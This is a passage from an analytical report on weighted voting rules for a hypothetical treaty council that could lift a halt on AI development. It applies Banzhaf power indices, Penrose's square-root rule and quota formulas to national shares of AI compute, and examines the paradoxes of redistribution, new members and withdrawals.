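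The cluster data are also a sample. A chart in the blueprint shows a total of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 in October 2025. (An H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and the unit converts other chips according to how many operations they can perform.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the sample probably covered less than a tenth of it. The missing part may differ from what was counted, especially in China, where information is scarce. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in the cluster data as lower bounds.

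Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest estimate of where AI compute is located, based on customs records and data on domestically made chips. By its release in October 2026, an estimated 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures compute by owner instead. By its count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. The total American share must be higher, because the remaining 24% or so includes smaller American owners such as Tesla, which Epoch AI groups under "Other". Google held about a quarter of the world total. If each country got votes for the chips owned by companies headquartered there, Google's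 chips alone would give the United States as many votes as B, C, D and E have together.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Compute acquired, by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Compute acquired, by owner's nationality | to end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% |

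Whichever of these counts the treaty adopts, the United States could lift the halt alone with a two-thirds quota, and nobody could lift it without the United States. China's position is much less certain.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of unit. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service, gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Measuring by electricity also raises China's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to derive a Chinese share of around 11% in gigawatts, about double the share by computing power. A treaty that allocated votes by number of chips or electricity use would therefore reward states for having inefficient hardware. Counting data centres would be cruder still, because the count doesn't show how much AI computing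 each one can do. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from just over 5% to perhaps 8 or 9%.

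### Counting by location or by owner

Counting AI chips by location or by owner gives different votes because companies build data centres abroad. If companies based in A own every AI chip in C, counting by owner moves C's 5 votes to A. The weights are then 80, 15, 0, 3 and 2, instead of the 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 given by location.

At a quota of 80, A can now lift the halt alone, so B, D and E have lost all their power even though their votes have not changed. At a quota of 85, A needs 5 more votes instead of 10. D and E can supply them without C, so the chance that either is decisive doubles, from 6.25% to 12.5%. A rule that moves votes from C to A can therefore eliminate D and E's power or increase it, depending on the quota.

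The published shares produce shifts just as large. To keep the calculation simple, the next table assumes three members, the United States, China and the rest of the world combined. Each cell shows whose votes the United States would need to lift the halt. Purely as a test, the last row assumes that other American companies own half of the compute that doesn't belong to Chinese owners or the five large American firms.

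| Counting rule | Votes (US, China, everyone else) | Quota 80 | Quota 85 | Quota 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | 75, 15, 10 | either | either | China |
| Compute acquired, by location | 72, 10, 18 | either | everyone else | everyone else |
| By owner, five American companies only | 71, 5, 24 | everyone else | everyone else | everyone else |
| By owner, with half the remainder American | 83, 5, 12 | nobody | either | everyone else |

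Where "either" appears, the game is the same as the council with 50, 49 and 1 votes. The United States has a Banzhaf index of 60% and the other two members have 20% each. Where the United States needs one particular partner, it shares the power equally with that partner and the third member is a null player.

So at a quota of 80, China can be as powerful as everyone else combined or a null player. If computing power is counted by owner, China is a null player in both versions. When only the five large companies count as American, the United States and China have 76 votes together, too few to lift the halt. When half of the remainder also counts as American, the United States has 83 votes and can lift the halt alone. It would reach 80 if American companies owned 9 of the 24 unassigned percentage points, a little over a third.

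At a quota of 90, the cluster data give China a veto and make everyone else a null player, while the customs data reverse these roles. The two counts by location differ in date as well as method, so the distribution of computing power may have changed between them. Even so, a negotiator relying on the older count would expect a veto and might have no voting power at all.

Even that result depends on rounding. On the customs data, the United States and everyone else together have exactly 90 votes if China has 10, but Epoch AI gives China's share only as "about 10%". If the true figure were 10.1%, the other two would have 89.9 votes, a tenth of a vote short of the quota, and China would go from null player to veto player. An auditor should look for totals at or near the quota, then move each share up and down by a percentage point and see who gains or loses a veto.

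The smuggled chips fall near such a threshold. If the count is by owner and the quota is 80, China is a null player when smuggling brings its share to 8%, because China and the United States then have only 79 votes together. At 9% they have 80, and China is as powerful as everyone else. The chips would presumably have to appear in an official register before they could earn votes. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of AI-relevant chips and data centres to stop states from hiding them. The same registry could supply the weights for a vote, in which case China would have to choose between concealing the chips and voting with them.

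Treating all the other states as one member is also a problem, because they are unlikely to vote together. Suppose their 18 votes on the customs count belong to 18 states with 1 vote each. At a quota of 85, the United States needs 13 more votes, so it needs 3 of the small states if China votes "yes" and 13 if China votes "no". If each state votes by coin toss, as the Banzhaf measure assumes, at least 13 of the 18 vote "yes" only about 5% of the time. China's vote therefore nearly always decides the outcome when the United States is in favour.

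| Quota 85, votes by location | Everyone else as one member | Everyone else as 18 members |
|---|---|---|
| United States' Banzhaf measure | 50% | 52.4% |
| China's Banzhaf measure | 0 | 47.6% |
| Everyone else's Banzhaf measure | 50% | 1.2% each |

Both columns use the same shares and quota, but at a quota of 80, splitting the small states lowers China's Banzhaf measure from 25% to 12%. After the split, the United States needs only 8 of the 18 small states to reach the quota without China, and in most combinations of votes at least 8 vote yes.

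Treating the eighteen states as equal is no more realistic than treating them as a single bloc. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI chip site in operation, so they would have no votes if only known sites counted. Europe's major reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than the single complex Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

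States would also disagree about whether it was fairer to count computing power by its location or by its owner's headquarters. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares what each country's companies do in the AI industry with what happens on its territory. Swiss companies had nine positions in the supply chain, such as making a particular component, but only one was on Swiss soil. Vietnam's companies had one position, while its territory hosted four. A country like Vietnam would want votes based on location, and one like Switzerland would prefer headquarters. These positions cover the whole supply chain, so they don't translate directly into votes weighted by computing power, but the same disagreement would arise.

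Liu and Turobov add that a government does not necessarily control an activity just because the company is headquartered or the site is located in its territory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes the same caveat about its figures for China, which count chips bought by private companies. Ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of the chips they use, and Chinese companies can rent computing capacity abroad that gives China no votes, whether votes are assigned by the chips' location or by their owner.

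A clause that gave members votes "in proportion to their AI computing capacity" would not settle how to count that capacity. Depending on the count, at a quota of 80 the United States could decide alone, could need the support of any one other member, or could gain nothing from China's consent. A workable clause would have to specify the unit, the date of the count and the treatment of foreign-owned sites, and attach the resulting list of votes. The negotiators could then calculate each member's power from that list before they agreed to the quota.

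## What happens to voting power when shares or members change

A treaty's list of voting weights starts to go out of date as soon as anyone buys more chips. Each update may move only a point or two between members, but their voting power can stay the same through several updates and then change abruptly.

### Small changes in votes

In the council with 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 votes and a quota of 90, A and B together have exactly enough votes to meet the quota. Suppose B's share of the world's computing power then falls and C's rises, one point at a time. The table gives each member's Banzhaf index in percent.

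| B's votes | C's votes | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 6 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 13 | 7 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 8 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Moving one vote from B to C leaves A and B with 89 votes, so they need a third member, and any of the other three will do. D and E gain as much power as C, although their votes haven't changed. Moving a second vote doesn't change anyone's power. Moving a third makes E a null player again, because A and B now need 3 more votes and E has only 2. When B falls to 10 votes, it loses its veto because the other four members then have the 90 votes needed.

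At a quota of 80, the most important change is A reaching 80 votes, because it could then lift the halt alone. If A takes votes from B, its index rises from 61.9% at 75 votes to 78.9% at 79, where it still needs one partner, and to 100% at 80. The Banzhaf measure rises only from 93.8% to 100% between 79 and 80 votes, because four members voting at random would all vote "no" only one time in 16. But four governments determined to keep the halt would lose their ability to block A once it had 80 votes.

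A member can even lose power when it gains votes. Suppose a review changes the votes to 78, 16, 2, 2 and 2, with the quota still at 80. B gains one vote, but its index falls from 14.3% to 5.3%, because A now needs only 2 more votes and can get them from any other member. This is called the *paradox of redistribution*, and Fischer and Schotter argued in 1978 that it was inevitable.

Some apparent paradoxes come from the index rather than the voting rule. At a quota of 85 and with the original votes, A needs either B or all three small members to win. If A gives one vote to B, the small members no longer have enough votes to help A reach the quota, so A can win only with B. Yet A's Banzhaf index rises from 47.4% to 50%. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) calls this the donation paradox. A's Banzhaf *measure* falls, as it should, from 56.3% to 50%. The index rises only because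 C, D and E have lost all their power and the remaining members' figures must still add up to 100%. In the earlier example, B's measure also fell, from 18.8% to 6.3%, so B did lose power. An auditor comparing an old list of votes with a new one should therefore use the measure.

### How quickly shares can move

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, about 62% of the capacity is less than a year old, so a member's share depends mostly on what it has bought recently. If a member has a share $s$ of the existing capacity and buys a share $b$ of everything added, its share after the world total has grown by a factor $G$ is

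$$b + \frac{s-b}{G}$$

Suppose B has 15% of world capacity and buys 10% of the new capacity. Its share falls to 14% once the total has grown by a quarter, which takes less than three months at the recent pace. If the total grew by only 10% a year, this would take more than two years. At the recent pace, A would go from 75% to 80% in about nine months if it bought 85% of the new capacity.

Real shares have moved by similar amounts. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American owners had 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The Chinese companies' share fell. The measured speed of change also depends on the unit. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A halt that restricted only training might not slow chip purchases much, since companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

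New statistics could have the same effect as new chips, since the Federal Reserve's figures for Chinese clusters are only lower bounds. If B had 14 votes and a better survey raised that to 15 at C's expense, then C, D and E would become null players again at a quota of 90.

### New members

When the European Economic Community grew from six members to nine in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell but its power rose. Felsenthal and Machover list the new weights as 10 votes each for Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, 5 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, 3 each for Denmark and Ireland, and 2 for Luxembourg. The quota was 41 out of 58, almost the same percentage as before. Luxembourg's share dropped from 1/17 of the votes (5.9%) to 2/58 (3.4%), and it went from having a quarter as many votes as France to a fifth as many.

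With 2 votes, Luxembourg was decisive whenever the other "yes" votes came to 39 or 40. The other five founding members together had 40 votes, as did the four large states. Under the old weights, the five founding members had never needed Luxembourg, but now they were one vote short without it. Luxembourg was decisive in five of the 256 ways the others could vote, so its Banzhaf measure rose from zero to 2.0%. France's fell from 31.3% to 20.7%.

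Brams and Affuso called this the *paradox of new members*. Newcomers change the totals that the other members can reach, so a vote that could not affect the result before may now do so. In 1981 Greece joined with 5 votes and the quota rose to 45. Luxembourg's measure increased again, to 5.1%, the same as Denmark's and Ireland's. All the other states had votes in multiples of five, so a proposal with 40 of their votes needed 5 more, and any two of the three smallest states could supply them. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Luxembourg's measure dropped back to 2.0%, although it had 2 votes throughout. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to "blunders in allocating weights".

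A council on AI might well gain new members with substantial votes. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade, and lists announced projects that include a 5-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates. Suppose such a country joined the five-member council with 5 votes. If the quota stayed at 90 votes, B would lose its veto, because A and the four small members would have 90 votes without it. If the quota were instead kept at 90% of the total, it would rise to 94.5 and B would keep its veto. C's Banzhaf measure would then rise from zero to 9.4%, because A and B together would fall a few votes short and C could supply them.

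### Withdrawals

The same question arises when a member leaves. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to reset the quota. The council could keep the same percentage of the total votes, the same number of votes, or the same gap between the quota and the total, which is the number of "no" votes a proposal can survive. If B leaves when the quota is 90, the remaining members have 85 votes, and the three methods give very different results.

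| What stays the same | New quota | Who can lift the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The percentage (90%) | 76.5 of 85 | A with any other member |
| The number of votes (90) | 90 of 85 | nobody |
| The "no" votes a proposal can survive (10) | 75 of 85 | A alone |

If B is China, its departure might end the halt in practice anyway. A small member's departure can also matter. In Kirsch and colleagues' example, [3; 3, 1, 1, 1], the small members can win only if all three vote together. When one leaves, the other two become null players if the council keeps the quota at the same percentage or number of votes. Kirsch and colleagues say this also happens under the third method, but that seems to be a mistake. The quota would fall to 2, so the two remaining small members could still win together, and each one's Banzhaf index would double from 10% to 20%.

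Kirsch and colleagues calculated that Britain's departure from the European Union lowered the Banzhaf indices of the eight smallest remaining states in the Council, even though every remaining state then had a larger share of both the membership and the population. A proposal in today's Council needs the support of 55% of the states that together have 65% of the population. (A further rule about blocking minorities makes almost no difference.) Malta's index fell by 4.4%, while Poland's rose by 28.9%.

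Rounding largely explains this. Before Brexit, 55% of 28 states was 15.4, so a proposal needed 16 states. Afterwards, 55% of 27 was 14.85, so it needed 15. Small states get most of their power from this count of states, because they add little population. If the requirement had stayed at 16, Malta's index would have risen by 24.4% and Germany's would have fallen by 2.7%. If a second state left, the requirement would stay at 15 of the remaining 26. Studies summarised by Kovács and colleagues find that this would help small states at the expense of large ones.

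Malta's share of the total voting power fell mainly because the larger states' chances of being decisive rose. Malta's own chance barely changed, as implied by the factor Kirsch and colleagues give for converting the change in the index into a change in the Banzhaf measure. They also tested a proposed system that gives states votes in proportion to the square root of their population, with a single quota recalculated for the new membership. Under that system, all the remaining states' indices would have risen by almost the same amount, about 8.9%.

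Enlargement could help small states for similar reasons. Kovács and colleagues examined what would happen if six Western Balkan countries joined the EU. The EU's population would grow by only 3.9%, but the required number of states would rise from 15 to 19. The smallest members would gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would lose power. Malta's Banzhaf index is now 1.74%. Montenegro, which is similar in population to Malta, would have 1.80% in a union of 33 and 1.41% in a union of 36.

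Rounding probably accounts for part of this too. A proposal needs support from 55.6% of the states in a union of 27 or 36, but 57.6% in a union of 33, because 55% of 33 is 18.15, which the EU must round up to 19.

### Splitting and merging

One member's votes can also be split between two members. If votes follow the location of chips, companies that move data centres abroad move votes with them. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a research institute in Washington, reports that Silicon Valley companies are exploring such moves and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hope to benefit. At a quota of 75, A decides alone in the five-member council. If its companies moved computing power worth five points to a Gulf member, A would need a partner. Outcomes would stay the same if that member always voted with A, but A could no longer be sure of them.

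Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) show in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that when a member splits into several, its combined share of the power can rise, fall or stay the same. In their examples, three members have 2 votes each, and one splits into two members with 1 vote each.

| Quota | Banzhaf index before the split | Joint index after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
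| 5 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Merging the two halves again reverses each change. At a quota of 6, every member has to agree both before and after the split, so the council goes from three equal members to four, and the two halves together have half of the total index instead of a third. But a government that controlled both halves couldn't do anything new, since it already had a veto. The higher index would matter if the council handed out chips or money in proportion to it, and Aziz and colleagues are mainly interested in payments of this kind. They prove that splitting in two can at most double a member's index.

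At a quota of 5, the split is risky if the halves might disagree. The undivided member has a veto, but after the split, the other two members need only one of the halves to reach the quota.

The Banzhaf measure is again easier to interpret. Aziz and colleagues proved that when a member splits in two, the numbers of coalitions in which each half is decisive add up to exactly twice the original member's number. The split also doubles the number of possible coalitions, so the halves' measures always add up to the original's. Any change in their joint Banzhaf index therefore comes from changes in other members' power. This equality holds for two members but can fail for three or more, as it did for France, Germany and Belgium in the 1958 Council.

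Those changes can be large. Suppose C, the European Union in the five-member council, splits its 5 votes into 3 and 2 when the quota is 80. The two parts have measures of 12.5% and 6.3%, which sum to C's original 18.8%. But D's measure doubles from 6.3% to 12.5%, because D can now make up the 5 votes A needs by joining either part. D would therefore benefit if the EU's members stopped voting as one, despite having no part in that decision.

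Working out whether a member could gain voting power by splitting into several members is computationally hard in general. Aziz and colleagues show that it becomes easy when the numbers of votes are small, so the difficulty would not stop members of a council with 100 votes from finding such a split.

### Updating the votes

An auditor can prepare for all these changes with the same procedure:

1. Recalculate each member's Banzhaf measure, power to block and power to initiate before any new list of votes takes effect, and do so for every voting rule in the treaty.
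2. List the changes in share that would create or remove a veto or a null player, or let one member lift the halt alone.
3. Estimate how soon each change could happen, using recent purchases and likely corrections to the data.
4. Repeat the calculation with each plausible member added, removed or split.

For the original five-member council, the second step would produce a list like this one:

| Quota | Change in share | Result |
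|---|---|---|
| 80 | A gains 5 points | A can lift the halt alone |
| 80 | A gains 2 points from B | E becomes a null player |
| 80 | A loses 1 point to C | D and E become null players |
| 80 | B gains more than 5 points | B gets a veto |
| 90 | B loses 1 point to C | C, D and E gain some power |
| 90 | B loses 5 points | B loses its veto |

The negotiators could avoid most of these changes by fixing the votes permanently. The European Community fixed them between enlargements, and Germany still had the same 10 votes as France in 1995, although reunification had made it much larger. With fixed votes, every government knows its power in advance. Governments also can't gain votes by buying chips, an incentive that would conflict with the treaty's aim of restraining AI.

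But votes based on computing power would become outdated much faster than votes based on population. If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, it would be about 119 times larger after five years, and the chips that determined the original votes would make up less than 1% of it. That pace may not last, since Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year from 2024. Even so, a state that had overtaken others might threaten to leave unless it got more votes, and the votes were weighted mainly to keep such states in the treaty.

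Periodic reviews would keep the votes closer to members' actual shares. But if changing the votes requires a high quota, a member can block the loss of its veto, as the United States can at the International Monetary Fund. If updates are automatic, a member could become able to lift the halt alone without anyone having agreed to it. A member would also have a reason to buy chips just before the count and call a vote just after it.

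A reasonable compromise would be to review the votes on fixed dates and publish the power calculations with each new list. For the first year after a review, the rules could require a proposal to lift the halt to pass under both the old and new votes. A member whose votes had just risen from 75 to 80 would then still need another member's support.

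## Choosing weights and a quota for the power intended

A drafter has to start with the power each member ought to have and find the votes and quota that would produce it, whereas an auditor calculates the power that a given voting rule produces. One government may argue that power should follow computing capacity, because the states with the most chips give up the most. Another may argue that it should follow population, because lifting the halt too early would endanger everybody. Mathematics can't settle this political dispute, but it can show what each position implies and whether any rule delivers it.

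The target also has to include how easily the council can act. If three equal members each vote by coin toss, a proposal passes 87.5% of the time when it needs one vote, 50% when it needs two, and 12.5% when it needs all three.

### Equal influence for every citizen

Penrose gave the best-known answer in 1946, while considering how the UN General Assembly might distribute its votes. He wanted every citizen of every country to have the same influence. A citizen's influence depends on two votes, one at home that determines the government's position and one among governments in the council.

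Suppose a state has an odd number of citizens, $N = 2j+1$, and its government follows the majority. One citizen's vote decides the government's position only if the other $2j$ citizens split evenly. If they all vote by tossing a fair coin, the chance of this is

$$P = \binom{2j}{j}\frac{1}{2^{2j}}$$

This is 1/2 for three citizens and 3/8 for five. For large populations, a standard approximation for factorials gives

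$$P \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

Each citizen has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being decisive in a state of 1 million people, and about a 1 in 12,500 chance in a state of 100 million. Each citizen of the larger state therefore has a tenth of the influence, although the population is a hundred times as large.

If the state's own Banzhaf measure in the council is $\psi$, a citizen's chance of deciding the council's vote is

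$$\psi\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

This is the same in every state only if $\psi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, which is Penrose's *square-root rule*. A state with a hundred times the population should have ten times the power.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give a second argument for square-root weights, which may be more intuitive to the many people who think votes in proportion to population sound fairer. A government can't split its vote, so it also casts the votes of the citizens who disagree with it. If $k$ of $N$ citizens are on one side, the two sides cancel out except for a margin of $|2k-N|$ people. If each citizen votes by coin toss, the average margin is about $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$, so it also grows with the square root of the population, from some 800 people in a state of 1 million to 8,000 in a state of 100 million.

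They also describe a union with one state of 80 million people and eight states of 10 million. The last column of this table compares the influence of one citizen of the large state with that of one citizen of a small state.

| Votes | Quota | Large state's Banzhaf measure | Each small state's | Citizen's influence, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | more than half | 99.6% | 0.4% | 90 to 1 |
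| Square root of population | more than half | 71.1% | 16.4% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Square root of population | 68.5% | 35.9% | 14.1% | 0.9 to 1 |

With proportional votes, the large state has exactly half the total and needs only one of the eight other states to pass a motion. Each of its citizens then has 90 times as much influence as a citizen of a smaller state.

The derivation assumes that citizens make up their minds independently, which real electorates don't quite do, and the right weights depend heavily on this assumption. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) summarises work by Beisbart and Bovens, who compared two aims. The first is to make people as well off as possible in total, and the second is to make them equally well off. If the interests of people in the same state are unrelated, square-root weights do best on both aims. If everyone in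 a state wants the same thing, the first aim calls for votes in proportion to population and the second for one vote per state.

### The Jagiellonian quota

Penrose's rule is about power, so giving states square-root *votes* isn't enough to satisfy it. In the table above, those votes gave citizens of the large state one and a half times the influence of citizens of the other states until the quota rose to 68.5%.

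In May 2004, just after the European Union had grown to 25 members, Życzkowski and Słomczyński of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków proposed a new voting system for it. *Voting in the European Union* (2004) combined votes proportional to the square root of each state's population with a quota of 62%, a system the press called the "Jagiellonian Compromise". They had calculated each state's ratio of power to votes at different quotas and found that the ratios for all 25 states were almost equal at about 62%.

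They later found a formula for this quota. If $w_i$ is member $i$'s share of the votes, and the shares add up to 1, then

$$q^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\right)$$

If every member votes by coin toss, the "yes" votes average half the total, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. The formula therefore puts the quota one standard deviation above the average. When there are many members and none is too large, the totals form a bell curve. A member with share $w$ is decisive when the others' total falls less than $w$ short of the quota, so its power is the area of a strip of width $w$ under the curve. A bell curve is almost straight one standard deviation from its centre, so the strip's area, and therefore the member's power, is nearly proportional to its share of the votes.

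Each member's share of the power can be very close to its share of the votes. In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that in a union of 27 states with a quota of 61.4%, Germany would have 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power, and Malta would have 0.66% of each. They report that some international associations, including the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement, already allocate votes by square roots.

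The best quota changes whenever populations do, which would be awkward to write into a treaty. Życzkowski and Słomczyński therefore averaged it over random populations and obtained a simpler version for $M$ members:

$$q \approx \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi M}}$$

This gives 60.9% for 27 members and 64.6% for 15.

In a large council, the original formula gives a power to act of about 16%, because roughly that much of a bell curve's area lies more than one standard deviation above the centre. By coincidence, this is close to the 15.1% for a council of fifteen equal members that requires ten votes. The derivation does not include the danger of a wrong decision, so the quota is not a recommended level of caution. The quota also depends on the idea of fairness used. With square-root votes and large populations, a quota of 50% minimises the average number of citizens whom the council misrepresents.

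Kurz and Napel (2012) point out in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* that the formula also requires every share to be much smaller than $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. The five-member council with 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 votes is far from meeting this condition, since its largest share is 0.75 and the square root is 0.77. The formula gives a quota of 88.4%, or 89 votes, at which A and B each have half the power and the other three members have none.

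### Square roots of computing power

A negotiator who knows Penrose's square-root rule might propose giving each state votes in proportion to the square root of its computing power. The five members would then have about 48, 22, 12, 10 and 8 votes.

A could then no longer lift the halt alone at any quota above half the votes. At a quota of 51 or 52, the other four could lift it without A, since they have 52 votes between them. At 78 votes, the quota from the formula, the members' Banzhaf indices are 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, fairly close to their shares of the votes.

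But Penrose's argument doesn't support these votes. The square root in his rule comes from the chance that a large number of people split evenly, whereas these votes are based on chips. Taking square roots of compute shares only narrows the gaps between them. A cube root would narrow the gaps further, giving A 38%, and equal votes would eliminate them. Square roots need a different defense, perhaps as a compromise that the state with the most chips and the states with few can both accept.

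Applying the rule to population gives a very different result. In a council of all the world's states, based on 2005 populations, China would have about 5.0% of the votes, India 4.6% and the United States 2.4%.

Rounding also affects E's power. With unrounded square roots and the unrounded quota of 77.9%, A, B and E together fall short by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In whole votes, they have exactly the 78 they need, which raises E's index from 5.3% to 10%.

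### Working back from power to votes

Mathematicians call the drafter's task the *inverse problem*. Given the power each member should have, it asks for the voting rule that comes closest.

Votes can be any numbers, but small councils have surprisingly few rules that really differ. With three members there are eight, if it doesn't matter which member takes which place. Kurz (2012), in *On the inverse power index problem*, shows that they produce only four sets of Banzhaf indices:

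- 100%, 0 and 0
- 60%, 20% and 20%
- 50%, 50% and 0
- one-third each

Four members have only 12 possible sets of power shares, and three members have fewer. So if the United States, China and a bloc of everyone else agreed that their power should be 50%, 30% and 20%, no combination of votes and quota could produce those shares.

If the five-member council wanted power to match its members' compute shares of 75%, 15%, 5%, 3% and 2% (A to E), the closest of the 117 rules available to five members would give A 78.9% of the power and each of the others 5.3%. A quota of 76 or 77 already produces this result. The differences from the targets add up to 19.5 percentage points, and B has only as much power as E despite its larger compute share.

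Kurz and Napel measured this kind of gap for a wide range of targets. They also tested the shortcut of using the target shares as votes and taking the quota from the Jagiellonian formula. The table gives the median total gap, in percentage points. For ten or more members, the targets are a random sample, and the best rule is the best one a computer search found.

| Members | Different weighted rules | Gap with the best rule | Gap with the shortcut |
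|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 117 | 10.1 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 29,373 | 4.2 | 18.9 |
| 10 | unknown in 2012 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 15 | unknown in 2012 | 0.1 | 6.1 |

A council of fifteen can therefore have almost any distribution of power its members agree on, if they are willing to search for the weights that produce it. Members of a council of five don't have that range of choice, so they would do better to discuss which coalitions should win.

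Some divisions of power cannot be achieved even in larger councils. For example, two leading AI states might well consider requesting three-quarters of the power for one and a quarter for the other, with nothing for the remaining members. In a council of only two, the power can be split only 100–0 or 50–50. Kurz found that adding members with a little power helps, but with as many as 16 the best rule still misses the target by about 38 percentage points in total.

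A computer can in principle check every rule for councils of up to nine members, although there are almost a billion rules for nine. For slightly larger councils, Kurz turned the problem into an integer linear program. Each coalition gets a variable that is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and the program requires that adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Further conditions ensure that some set of votes and a quota can produce this pattern of wins and losses. For the Banzhaf index, the program tests whether any rule comes within a given distance of the target, then repeatedly halves the range of possible distances until it finds the smallest. A similar program for the Shapley–Shubik index took 69 hours to solve the problem for eleven members on the hardware of the time.

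Most analysts use a quicker method called hill climbing. They start with votes equal to the target, calculate each member's power, give more votes to members with too little power and fewer to those with too much, and repeat. Laruelle and Widgrén published the earliest such procedure in 1998, and *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (2012) tested and refined it. Hill climbing can stop at a rule that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) proves that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find the exact answer for either the Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik index.

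Changing one member's votes can also change the power that the drafter had already settled for the others. In the 1958 Council, by Kurz's figures, one extra vote for the Netherlands would have cut Belgium's Banzhaf index from 14.3% to 6.3%, with Belgium's votes and the quota unchanged. Negotiators who trade votes in the last hours of a conference should recalculate every member's index after each trade.

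### Requiring a number of members as well

A drafter can also keep the weighted votes and add a second condition, as the 1958 Council did with its four-state rule. According to Forethought, the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries, requires amendments to have the support of three-fifths of its members and four-fifths of the votes.

In the five-member council, that means three members and 80 votes. A with B, or A with C, has enough votes but is now one member short. A with any two others meets both requirements. The table gives the Banzhaf indices and the power to act in percent.

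| Members required, with 80 votes | A | B | C | D | E | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 61.9 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 40.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 47.8 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 34.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 3.1 |

A keeps its veto under the three-member condition. B's and C's indices fall slightly, but their Banzhaf measure stays at 18.8%, and D's and E's triples to the same figure. B's power to block rises from 23% to 27%.

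The condition also removes most of the sensitivity to small changes in votes. With three members required, every quota from 51 to 80 gives the same result, because A and any two others have at least 80 votes and the four members other than A have only 25. At a quota of 51, power stays the same if companies move data centres or a new survey corrects China's share, as long as A has at least 51 votes. The published counts all put the United States above 70%, so the disputed choice between counting by location and by owner would no longer affect anyone's power. The drafter could also write the rule as [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], which needs no compute data.

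B might object that its 15 votes have become worth no more than E's 2. In the European Union, a double condition hurts medium-sized countries instead. Słomczyński and Życzkowski compared their square-root system with the rule in the draft European Constitution, which required the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. Countries in the middle lose under such a rule because the population test helps the largest states and the count of states helps the smallest.

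| | Banzhaf index, draft Constitution | Banzhaf index, square-root votes with a 61.4% quota |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.87% | 9.54% |
| Spain | 6.37% | 6.79% |
| Greece | 2.88% | 3.49% |
| Malta | 1.58% | 0.66% |

*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) found that when a proposal must also win the support of a large number of states, the fairest quota of square-root votes becomes so high that very few coalitions win.

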